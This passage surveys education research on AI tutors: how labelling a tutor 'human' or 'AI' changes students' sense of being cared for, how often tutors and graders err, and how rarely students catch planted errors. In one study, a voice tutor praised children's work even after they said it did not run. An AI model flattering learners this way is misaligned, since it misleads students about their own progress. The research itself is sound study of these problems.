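The same student often expresses both relief and complaints. The learner in China who no longer felt alone also said "I lose a lot of sleep over this" about the danger of relying on ChatGPT and then losing access or being unable to pay for it. Another learner in that study called ChatGPT "incredibly helpful and rewarding". Yet she accepted 24 of its 26 suggestions, described herself as clicking "accept, accept", and called the process meaningless because she would make the same mistakes next time.

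A student in Singapore praised the tool for giving feedback quickly, while the work was still fresh in mind, but feared that it "may have robbed me of the chance" to become immersed in the data. An Israeli student was relieved that he didn't have to read every article in full, but said he did not entirely believe the summaries.

In these cases, students mostly praise the tools' speed and support during the task and worry about what remains afterwards, so the praise and the worry are compatible.

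Sometimes, however, students find a chatbot both comforting and disappointing because it has no personal relationship with them. The Israeli student who could ask for a thousand explanations also said that contact with a lecturer feels more personal. A lecturer can take an interest in him and, for the same reason, lose patience with him, while a chatbot can do neither. The student whose chatbot "owes me nothing" valued this lack of a relationship, which other students regret.

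Making a chatbot warmer may therefore please one student and irritate another, as ChatGPT's compliments did. For the same reason, when a student describes a chatbot as impersonal on a questionnaire, it is unclear whether they mean it as criticism or praise unless a second question asks whether they minded.

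## Experiments on whether students feel cared for by an AI tutor

A student who finds a chatbot impersonal may be reacting to its wording or to the knowledge that it is a machine. Developers can change only the wording without deceiving students. Interviews rarely separate the two causes because students encounter both at once. Experiments can separate them by labeling the same messages, or the same tutor, "human" in one condition and "AI" in another.

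### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

One of these experiments, by Vu and colleagues, measured relatedness, one of the three basic needs in self-determination theory, which is associated with the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. According to the theory, people are more motivated from within, and feel better, when they satisfy all three:

- Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice. Tutors support it by offering choices, explaining why the material matters and asking for the student's view.
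- Competence is the sense of mastering something and improving. Clear expectations, well-timed hints and informative feedback all help.
- Relatedness is the sense of being connected to and cared about by others, which in education means mainly teachers, classmates and parents.

A chatbot can easily support a student's autonomy by letting them choose the next problem, or their competence by offering a useful hint. Relatedness, the feeling of being connected to others, is harder to support because it depends partly on what the student believes about whoever is replying. Vu and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of teaching with and without AI, in which students with AI reported more autonomy and competence but much smaller gains in relatedness. However, those studies measured how connected students felt to teachers and classmates, not to the AI.

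### One tutor under two labels

Vu and colleagues tested the effect of labeling a tutor "human" or "AI" with 27 students from introductory programming courses in autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Each student had two tutoring sessions of about 30 minutes by text chat, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor". Some students started with the "human tutor" and others with the "AI tutor". The same researcher wrote all the replies in both sessions. This is called a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person plays the machine.

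The students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did. The tutor started with general hints, made them more explicit if the student was stuck, and let students choose how hard the next problem should be. A script supplied greetings and praise, such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" Because a person types more slowly than a chatbot, the researchers told students they had delayed the AI's replies to allow time for reflection.

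After each session, students rated statements about the tutor and the session on a seven-point scale, scored from 0 to 6. The researchers added up the scores for each topic:

| What the statements measured | Highest possible score | Median, "human" tutor | Median, "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |
| Support for autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
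| Competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |

Students felt equally competent with both tutors. On the relatedness scale, the tutors' ratings differed most on "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me". Among the autonomy statements, they differed most on "I feel understood by the tutor", which students may have taken to mean emotional understanding. But the "AI" tutor's score of 16 averages 4 per statement, one step above neutral, so the typical student did not find it cold.

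In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 27 students said the two tutors' feedback felt similar, and 11 questioned whether an AI could offer genuine connection or care. One student got along better with the human tutor "simply because the AI isn't real". Another objected when the "AI" tutor typed "haha", saying, "I know you're not actually laughing". A person had typed that message, so the laugh must have seemed false because of the "AI" label.

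The label made little difference to how students reacted to mistakes. They reported five mistakes under each label, such as the tutor marking a correct answer wrong, and usually excused them. One student forgave the human because "We humans make mistakes", while another attributed an error by the "AI" to its poor memory.

The human label also had disadvantages. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor, and one said that an AI "wouldn't judge" their mistakes. For some, the pressure was useful because it made them try harder. Students could also expect more warmth from a person. One opened the human session with "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain" and was frustrated when the tutor stuck to the script. The student said that thinking of the tutor as an AI made the experience less frustrating.

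### How reliable the difference is

The differences in relatedness and enjoyment are both statistically significant at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. But Vu and colleagues ran four tests, and if the label had no effect, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one such result. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, to bring that chance back to about 5%. None of the four differences met the corrected threshold of 0.0125 (0.05 / 4).

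The label may still have had an effect even though the result missed the threshold, because a study of only 27 students could easily miss a moderate one. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when scales overlap, and "I really liked the tutor" (relatedness) is close to "I enjoyed working with the tutor" (enjoyment). The scores suggest a relatedness gap, but its size is uncertain.

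The interviews support that reading, but they aren't fully independent evidence. The interviewer asked students why they had rated the two tutors differently, which invited them to think about what an AI lacks. The researcher who had played the tutor also analysed the transcripts.

The tutor may also have behaved differently under the two labels. For the first 10 students, the researcher used separate accounts named "Human Tutor" and "AI Tutor", and so knew which role to play. The researcher then worried that this knowledge might affect the tutoring, and from the 11th student on used a single account called "Tutor" for both sessions, with more generic greetings, and no longer knew what the student had been told. Vu and colleagues found no significant change after the switch in the tutor's supportive or informal language, or in how the two conditions compared on message counts, message length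 or session time. But a comparison of 10 students with 17 would detect only large changes.

The researchers also did not check whether students believed the labels. Several said the human tutor seemed like an AI, and one called it "scripted". Any student who thought both tutors were machines had little reason to rate them differently, so the study may underestimate the effect of believing the tutor is human.

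Although the tutor was the same, nine students said they chatted more socially with the tutor labelled human, and eight said they made more direct and specific requests to the one labelled AI. A student who jokes with a tutor will usually get a friendlier session, so some of the difference in relatedness may have come from how the label changed what students wrote, not from how they judged the replies. Experiments with fixed texts avoid this problem.

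### Feedback rated before and after its source is known

Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, gave 472 students two pieces of feedback on their own work, one from a teacher and one from an AI. The students rated both without knowing which was which, then learned the sources and rated both again. Their ratings of the AI feedback fell and their preference for the human feedback grew, across academic levels, genders and fields of study. Glessmer (2025) reports in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)* that students also rated AI feedback as significantly less genuine once they knew its source. Before they knew, most had assumed that the better feedback came from the teacher.

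Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, followed the same procedure with psychology students taking statistics at a British university in 2024–25. They analysed responses from 82 students and added a third kind of feedback, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised a teaching assistant's comments. The same model wrote the AI feedback. Students rated how far they associated each text with the words "authentic" and "sincere", which together measured genuineness:

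| Who wrote the feedback | Genuineness, source hidden (of 5) | Genuineness, source revealed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.11 | 3.67 | −0.44 |
| Teaching assistant, revised by AI | 3.82 | 3.84 | +0.02 |
| Teaching assistant | 3.19 | 3.32 | +0.13 |

Only the drop for AI feedback was significant. Its usefulness rating fell only slightly, from 4.12 to 4.03, so knowing the source mainly affected whether students thought the feedback was sincere. Students probably had not just become more critical the second time, because scores for the other two kinds of feedback stayed steady.

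Wording also mattered, since students rated the AI feedback as more genuine than the teaching assistants' comments even after learning that AI had written it. The conditions favored the AI, because each assistant marked about 30 students' work and had been asked for at least two or three lines, while the researchers had told Claude to be emotionally supportive. Still, the result shows that students can rate a warm, detailed comment above a brief human one even when they know it came from AI.

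The revised comments' score did not drop, although Claude had changed every comment. Students may accept a lot of AI wording if a teacher has been involved. They rated teaching assistants as far more credible than the AI (4.18 against 3.28), even though they found the AI's feedback more useful.

These ratings are limited as evidence of emotional disconnect, since a student might call AI feedback less "authentic" simply because no person wrote it, without feeling let down. Some students had also guessed the source before the reveal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 32 of the 82 correctly identified the AI feedback, and they put the figure at 60% for an earlier version of Nazaretsky's experiment. Those students learned nothing new from the reveal, so the average change probably understates the effect on students who were surprised.

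### Empathy with a human or an AI label

The largest experiments on labelling replies as human or AI concern emotional support rather than teaching. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an empathic reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some were labelled as human. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them. The result held across different language models, reply lengths and delays.

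People also found a supposedly human reply less empathic the more they believed that AI had helped to write it. This could be a problem for teachers who use a chatbot to polish their comments without saying so.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A student can read a reply and judge whether it describes the problem correctly, but a claim to care is credible only if the writer is capable of caring. An AI label therefore probably weakens a phrase such as "I feel for you" more than it weakens an accurate description of why the student is stuck.

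Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both the true author and the stated author of each message. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate, because the two effects cancelled out.

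The effect of a label can be modest. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice. Those who thought a human had written it rated it 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than those who thought it came from AI. At that difference, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher empathy rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. Advice labelled as from a human and an AI together scored no better than the "AI" advice, unlike the jointly written feedback in the statistics courses. Perhaps students gave their own teaching assistants more credit than readers gave an unknown doctor.

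People also don't always turn to the source they rate higher. Rubin and colleagues' participants consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar preference. A student may likewise find a chatbot's encouragement well written and still prefer encouragement from a teacher.

### A contrary result on trust

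Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2024), in *Embracing LLM Feedback*, report that students trusted a language model more than an educator, rating it higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence. The 169 participants, all German student teachers, saw a screenshot of feedback on an argumentative text, attributed to one or the other. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus suggest that people with little experience of AI start with high expectations of it and lose some trust as they use it more.

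However, the paper's reported scores suggest the opposite. Its trust scale ran from 1 for the favourable word, such as "professional", to 7 for the unfavourable one, such as "unprofessional". When participants had no further information about the provider, the language model averaged 3.34 for expertise and the educator 2.19. Unless the researchers reversed the scores before analysis, which the paper does not mention, participants trusted the educator more.

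Other results also suggest that lower scores on the trust questionnaire mean more trust. When participants received information about the language model, they rated its feedback as fairer (8.25 out of 10, up from 7.07), but its expertise score fell from 3.34 to 2.62, which makes sense if a low score means high expertise. Students who felt better about the feedback also tended to give lower trust scores. Only the raw data could settle this, but the study is weak evidence that students trust AI more. The same two researchers reached the same conclusion in an earlier study (2023) with the same questionnaire, so its scoring needs checking too.

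In *Quality counts?*, a newer study by one of these researchers, Ruwe and Kuklick (2026) showed 173 university students feedback labelled as coming from educators or from language models. The AI label reduced trust in the provider, but under both labels students preferred feedback with worked examples and references to the text over feedback with only an evaluation and a definition. The quality of the feedback appeared to matter more than the label. *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, an experiment on politeness, also found that participants rated a chatbot lower than a human on benevolence, the part of trust closest to caring.

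### Arguments for and against a warm chatbot

Vu and colleagues argue against removing kind words from a study companion, even if an AI label makes them seem less sincere. Some of their students found the "AI" tutor's encouragement helpful. One said its compliments made success seem possible despite a lack of confidence, and another took encouragement positively "regardless of the tutor". Warmth from an AI may still be useful, even if it works less well for some students.

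People can also appreciate kindness they know is automatic. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* tested a chatbot for coping with stress. One user knew a bot was replying but still felt it was "trying to be understanding". Others disliked the attempt, and one wrote, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying." Israeli students were similarly divided over ChatGPT's compliments.

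Some students also distrust a machine's praise because they doubt that it depends on their work, which is a separate concern from whether a machine can feel. Vu and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students discounted praise from a "computer" because they thought it was programmed to praise everyone. More specific praise could reduce that doubt. One of Vu and colleagues' students valued "nice thinking" because it confirmed that they were on the right track.

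The most serious objection is that warmth might affect lonely or anxious people too strongly. Few students want a study companion mainly for company, but those who use a general-purpose chatbot for homework can also talk to it about personal problems.

### Which adolescents prefer warmth

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied this risk with 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two conversations in which a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 in April 2025 and kept their lengths similar, at 175 and 179 words.

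In one version, the chatbot spoke like a friend, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it was supportive but plainer, saying that "AI doesn't experience feelings" and mentioning what many students feel or what research shows. In both versions, the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group again.

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents, for themselves | Parents, for their child |
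|---|---|---|
| Warmer, friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plainer | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages exclude participants who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 adolescents. About 60% of all 284 adolescents chose the warmer chatbot. Parents were more cautious, but over half of those counted also preferred it.

Adolescents rated the warmer chatbot higher than the plainer one for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5), trust (3.95 against 3.64) and human-likeness (4.03 against 3.30). They also rated it higher for helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88), a wider gap than for trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed equally helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not significant in a model that adjusted for background characteristics. But in a direct comparison of the ratings, a gap of that size would be very unlikely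 to arise by chance with this many participants, so the plainer style may have made the chatbot seem less helpful as well as less emotionally close.

The adolescents who preferred the warmer chatbot had poorer family relationships on average, according to their parents. They scored 46.6 on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the plainer one. They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress (55.8 against 51.6). Their parents rated their friendships lower than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

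Kim and colleagues worry that a chatbot that claims to care could lead such adolescents to rely on it emotionally, believe it has feelings and spend less time with people. They also acknowledge that it could help them, since they may have few other sources of support. The experiment measured neither the possible harms nor the benefit. Participants read finished conversations instead of chatting, and a single survey can't show whether distress leads to a preference for warmth or using warm chatbots adds to distress.

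The differences between the groups were modest, with chatbot preference accounting for only about 5% of the variation in family relationships and in anxiety. Most of the adolescents liked the warmer chatbot, so liking it is not in itself a sign of trouble. The conversation was about hurt feelings, so the results may not apply to older students who want help with calculus.

A study companion could encourage students without claiming to be proud or to care. For example, it could say that a student's second step was a clever way to simplify the problem, or that many people get stuck at this point. This would avoid the claims that students in several of these studies found false. The plainer chatbot was only a partial test of this approach, because it also referred to itself in the third person and spoke in generalities about "many students".

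## How often the answers are wrong and whether students notice

Experts checking replies have found error rates from 0.1% of messages to 17%. Students can tell whether a reply felt caring, but they usually need an expert to tell whether it was correct.

### What expert checks have found

The most detailed check of feedback to students comes from an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) analysed a mock exam that 70 students took on the StudyLabs platform in January 2024. GPT-4 (version 0613) commented on each student's answer to each exercise. The platform gave it the task, the lecturer's solution and the scoring guidelines.

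The author who grades the real exam read all 2,389 comments and found at least one error in 167 of them (7.0%). Errors were defined broadly, as anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second author checked only the flagged errors, so any that the first author missed are not counted. On average, each student received 2.4 faulty comments.

Two of the 38 exercises produced 64 of the 167 faulty comments, while 13 exercises produced none. In one of the two, on quartiles, the model kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, "children in the household" meant only yes or no, but the model treated it as a number of children. The students who most needed an explanation were more likely to get a faulty one, since about 11% of comments on wrong answers contained errors, compared with under 3% of comments on correct answers.

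Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. The first kind is frustrating, but most students can easily see what has gone wrong. For example, in ten comments the model rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the lecturer's solution gave 30 cents, and in a question about cats and dogs it added birds and fish. The second kind is a fluent explanation that is wrong or misleading. In eight comments, the model confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories don't, and a student who hasn't yet learned the difference has no reason to object.

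This distinction is the researchers' own judgement, since they did not test which errors students noticed. The errors evidently did little to reduce approval, because 93% of respondents to the end-of-course survey rated the comments as useful.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025) reports a far lower error rate from a trial in British schools. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had tuned for teaching. One of 17 human tutors read each LearnLM draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

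The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the other 926 and flagged five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One draft gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. Three others got the pupil's answer or the number of values wrong, and the fifth contained a stray foreign word.

The five errors are a minimum, because an error that a tutor overlooked and approved during a session would not be among the 926. LearnLM also had an easy task. Its instructions contained the question, an explanation of the correct answer, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception behind it. It mostly wrote one-line questions, which contain few statements that could be false.

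Many more drafts were accurate but inadequate. About a third of the tutors' edits, affecting roughly 9% of all drafts, clarified the facts or the context. In one case, LearnLM drafted a question about what "subtracting 0 from 20" meant in this context, and the tutor changed it to ask how many students were in the class.

Pupils did about as well with supervised LearnLM as with human tutors. After the chat, 93.0% of pupils with LearnLM corrected their mistake, compared with 91.2% of those with a human tutor. The LearnLM group also did better on the first question of the next topic (66.2% correct, compared with 60.7%), though that difference could be due to chance. A tutor vetted every LearnLM message, so these results don't show how well pupils would do with LearnLM alone.

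### Checks of 2026 models and a voice tutor

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader of a computer graphics exam that students in Saudi Arabia took in April 2026. The students wrote their answers by hand in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, checked the model's 400 comments on 20 exam papers and rated 95.0% as accurate, 3.2% as partly accurate and 1.8% (seven comments) as inaccurate.

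Six of the seven inaccurate comments concerned the only question that required a drawing. On the other 19 questions, the model made one inaccurate comment in 380. On the drawing question, only 3 of its 11 explanations of lost marks were accurate, partly because it sometimes responded to notes on the page instead of the drawing.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of 900 conversations, held between February 2025 and July 2026, with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up. Most of these chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers exported the data, but earlier conversations may have used older models. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the conversations for 29 kinds of failure and found incorrect content in 10.1% of them.

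The model's labels agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 45 conversations. But if 10% of conversations contain incorrect content, only four or five in the sample would have contained any, which is too few to show much about how well the model recognises false statements.

Other failures, which a check of accuracy alone would have missed, were much more common. In 53.8% of conversations the chatbots skipped a step that the teacher had required, and in 37.1% they overloaded the student with information or questions.

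*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) reports the highest error rate. In December 2025, 23 German children in grades 5 and 6 worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks, while talking to a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see their screens. Of its 1,170 replies about the tasks, 17.0% contained a central factual error and another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading. In 603 replies, the tutor had a mistake in the child's work to address, and it missed the mistake 61.5% of the time. One child complained that the tutor gave praise even when told that the program was not working.

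### Why these rates do not transfer

| Source | Model and task | What the percentage counts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, feedback on typed statistics answers | Comments with anything misleading or confusing | 7.0% |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | Tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, short maths hints | Drafts with a factual error, among those tutors edited | 0.1% of all drafts |
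| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6, feedback on handwritten exams | Inaccurate comments | 1.8% (5.0% with partly accurate ones) |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly Claude models, many subjects | Whole conversations with incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, spoken help with Scratch | Replies with a central factual error | 17.0% |

The error rates differ partly because the studies count different things. Half of the conversations in *EduWild* had seven messages or fewer. If a typical one contains three or four chatbot replies and errors fall at random, then errors in 10.1% of conversations mean errors in only about 3% of replies. The studies also define errors differently. AlGhamdi's rate nearly triples if partly accurate comments count as errors, as they probably would have in the Munich study.

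The choice of model can matter even more. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gave several models the same tutoring task, and about 96% of GPT-5's replies were factually correct, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. GPT-5 also judged the replies and may have favoured its own, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. A university that runs its course chatbot on a small model therefore can't rely on an error rate measured on a large one.

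The same model can do well on one question and fail on the next. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard physics tests, 100 times each. It was right in 76% of attempts at mechanics questions and 57% at electricity and magnetism questions. It could reply only with a single letter, so it might do better when it writes out a solution. It answered 11 of the 20 mechanics questions correctly every time and never answered three of them correctly. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts, so a student who asked again to check would have got the same wrong answer.

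Errors also depend on who is using the chatbot. Before the Scratch lessons, one of the researchers tested the tutor, starting each chat by describing the problem. The tutor missed 15.7% of the mistakes in that test, compared with 61.5% in the classroom. The model version had changed between the two, but the children's short prompts and less orderly programs probably made the task harder. A teacher who tries out a chatbot before term may get better answers than the students will.

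Instructions can also change how often chatbots are wrong. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten of the teachers' chatbots, including one that told them to check their reasoning and base claims on the available evidence. In a randomised experiment, 200 American college students played each chatbot's intended users. Incorrect content appeared in 2.1% of conversations with the added instructions and 10.3% of those without them.

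### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

The error detection rate is the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that students notice or report. To measure it, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested a chatbot for introductory statistics. According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an article from Li's university, the 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course and could consult the chatbot as they wished. For some participants, the chatbot made factual errors about the topic they were studying.

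Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid participants a small bonus for reports. Participants could also use an online textbook and search engines throughout. Even so, they had on average only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error.

Participants who encountered chatbot errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66% of the same problems right. Undetected errors also reduced learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at the subject.

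Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it. The group that received errors still achieved at least 38% of the other group's score, so more people seem to have succeeded despite an error than reported one. They may have trusted their own reasoning or not used the faulty reply. The study was quasi-experimental, with groups that were not fully random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in scores.

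Participants with little experience of chatbots and those whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Women and participants with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in their practice scores when they encountered errors.

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, but beginners know too little to notice a conflict. Others found the answers fluent and confident, so they assumed the chatbot knew more than they did, especially on a new topic, and didn't check. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors.

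Other studies found similar patterns for trust and knowledge. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, those who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, and those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. Making the chatbot warmer had no clear effect. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting good suggestions and rejecting misleading ones. Li therefore suggests holding a chatbot back until students have learned the basics, although many students want one because they haven't learned them yet.

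Younger learners may be even less critical. Before the Scratch lesson, the children watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, but 9 of the 23 still said they trusted its answers to always be correct. The children corrected the tutor in only 54 of their 1,216 spoken prompts, and some of those corrections were about its tone or pace.

### When students are asked to judge

Deutsch and Oca's engineering students did far better than Li's participants. The 38 students, all of whom had taken or were taking a relevant course, saw four short solutions by GPT-5.1, two correct and two wrong. They rejected the wrong ones in 70 of 76 judgements, or 92%. But they also rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76, or 21%. (One sentence in the paper says that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the figures show the opposite.)

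The difference is probably because Deutsch and Oca asked directly about each solution, so nobody had to think of checking it. Their participants were also familiar with the subject, while Li's were still learning theirs. A detection rate means little without the share of correct answers that students reject, because a student who rejected every answer would catch every error.

Students who used AI more often tended to make fewer correct judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca present this as poorer detection of hallucinations. But the score covered all four solutions, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes students rejected a correct one, so the heavier users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. With four questions and 38 students, the study is too small to tell.

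In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school-leavers eight maths puzzles in October 2024. Each puzzle came with a solution from GPT-4o, and half of the solutions were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong solutions and rejected 28.5% of the correct ones.

Many students who rejected a wrong solution had apparently sensed a mistake but could not solve the puzzle themselves. After rejecting a solution, students chose from four other answers. In the 69 cases where the rejected solution was wrong, they chose the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

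Students also reject good advice in actual study. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed conversations in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In 14.6% of attempts, they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. The 4% figure depends partly on how often ChatGPT was wrong.

### When wrong feedback did not prevent learning

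One experiment partly contradicts Li and colleagues' finding of harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, which worked on twelve maths problems. One group received only correct feedback from a language model, another received feedback that contained errors half the time, a third received feedback that always contained errors, and the fourth received no feedback.

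As expected, learners who received correct feedback improved more between the tests than those without feedback, but so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those given wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems than the group without feedback, and Steinbach and colleagues think they noticed the errors and therefore thought harder. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who already knew more maths were better at recognising faulty feedback.

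This is consistent with Li's results if most of Steinbach's learners caught the errors and most of Li's did not. Learners soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time. The group that received a mix of correct and wrong feedback is closer to ordinary use, and it did not gain significantly more than learners who received no feedback. The tests before and after used the same questions, so the study does not show whether learners could apply what they had learned to new ones.

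It is unclear how useful the learners found the wrong feedback. According to the published summary, the group that received only wrong feedback rated its feedback as more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs, but perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

### Shorter answers, warnings and expressed doubt

Li and the same collaborators then tested two changes to a science and maths chatbot to try to make its errors easier to catch. They describe the work in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction.

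The first was to shorten its replies. Learners got better at detecting logical errors, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see in a shorter reply. But they did not consult other resources more often, which they would need to do to catch a false claim that contains no contradiction.

The second change made the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If a chatbot sounds unsure about everything, learners can't tell from its uncertainty which answers are wrong, and some may stop using it. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal has to be more credible and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need help to stay engaged. To be credible, the chatbot would have to express uncertainty mainly when an answer is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual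 tests reward models for guessing.

General warnings have a similar weakness. Some students in Puppart and Aru's study first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. They rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% among students who read only a brief introduction. They also adopted slightly fewer of the wrong solutions (49% against 56%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

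*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a test of a one-sentence warning with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo in autumn 2025. Pupils who read that the maths tutor "can make mistakes" asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for those who didn't, but the two groups made about the same number of errors in their own work. The warning changed pupils' behaviour, but because the tutor followed fixed rules and was never wrong, the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps pupils catch a tutor's errors.

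### What complaints in a survey can count

A complaint about accuracy appears in a survey only if a student noticed an error, remembered it and chose to mention it. Suppose one chatbot gives a class of beginners 100 wrong answers and they notice 15%, while another gives an advanced class 20 wrong answers and they notice 75%. Both surveys can record 15 complaints, although the first chatbot made five times as many errors. Estimating the number of errors from complaints therefore requires a separate measure of the share of errors students notice.

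A low number of complaints is especially weak evidence that answers are accurate in an introductory course, where students know least. The Munich students were mostly in their first term, and nearly all of them approved of feedback that contained two or three faulty comments each. A fall in complaints over the years also doesn't prove an equal fall in errors. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors may be persuasive, so complaints could fall faster than errors. This may be another reason the share of British students put off by false results dropped from 51% to 35% in a year.

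Complaints can also be mistaken. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong and that students judge the answers as accurately as Deutsch and Oca's students did. They would reject about 46 of the wrong answers but also about 200 of the 950 correct ones, so four out of five rejections would be unjustified. Students who are not asked to judge every answer would object much less often, but when most answers are correct, even a slight tendency to doubt them can produce more false complaints than true ones. In *StudentBench* (2026), students disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers to quantitative practice problems, which the researchers count as disagreements rather than verified errors.

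## Whether students' ratings match what they learn

A chatbot's answers can be correct without teaching the student much. A direct measure of learning is the learning gain, the change in score between tests taken before and after study, both without AI help. Most of the course surveys described earlier had no such tests, but a few studies have collected students' ratings together with test scores, or with records of what students did after reading a reply.

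### Ratings and revisions in a programming course

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* covers 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a submission failed an automatic check, an AI tutor commented on it, and students could revise and resubmit as often as they liked. The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025, both running on GPT-4 and differing only in their instructions. The later tutor first picked the student's likely misconceptions from a list that instructors had written, then addressed those misconceptions in its comments.

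The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each comment with the student's next version of the code. This gave two measures:

- The relevance score is the share of sentences in the comment that influenced the student's edit.
- The success score is the share of those influential sentences that the student applied correctly.

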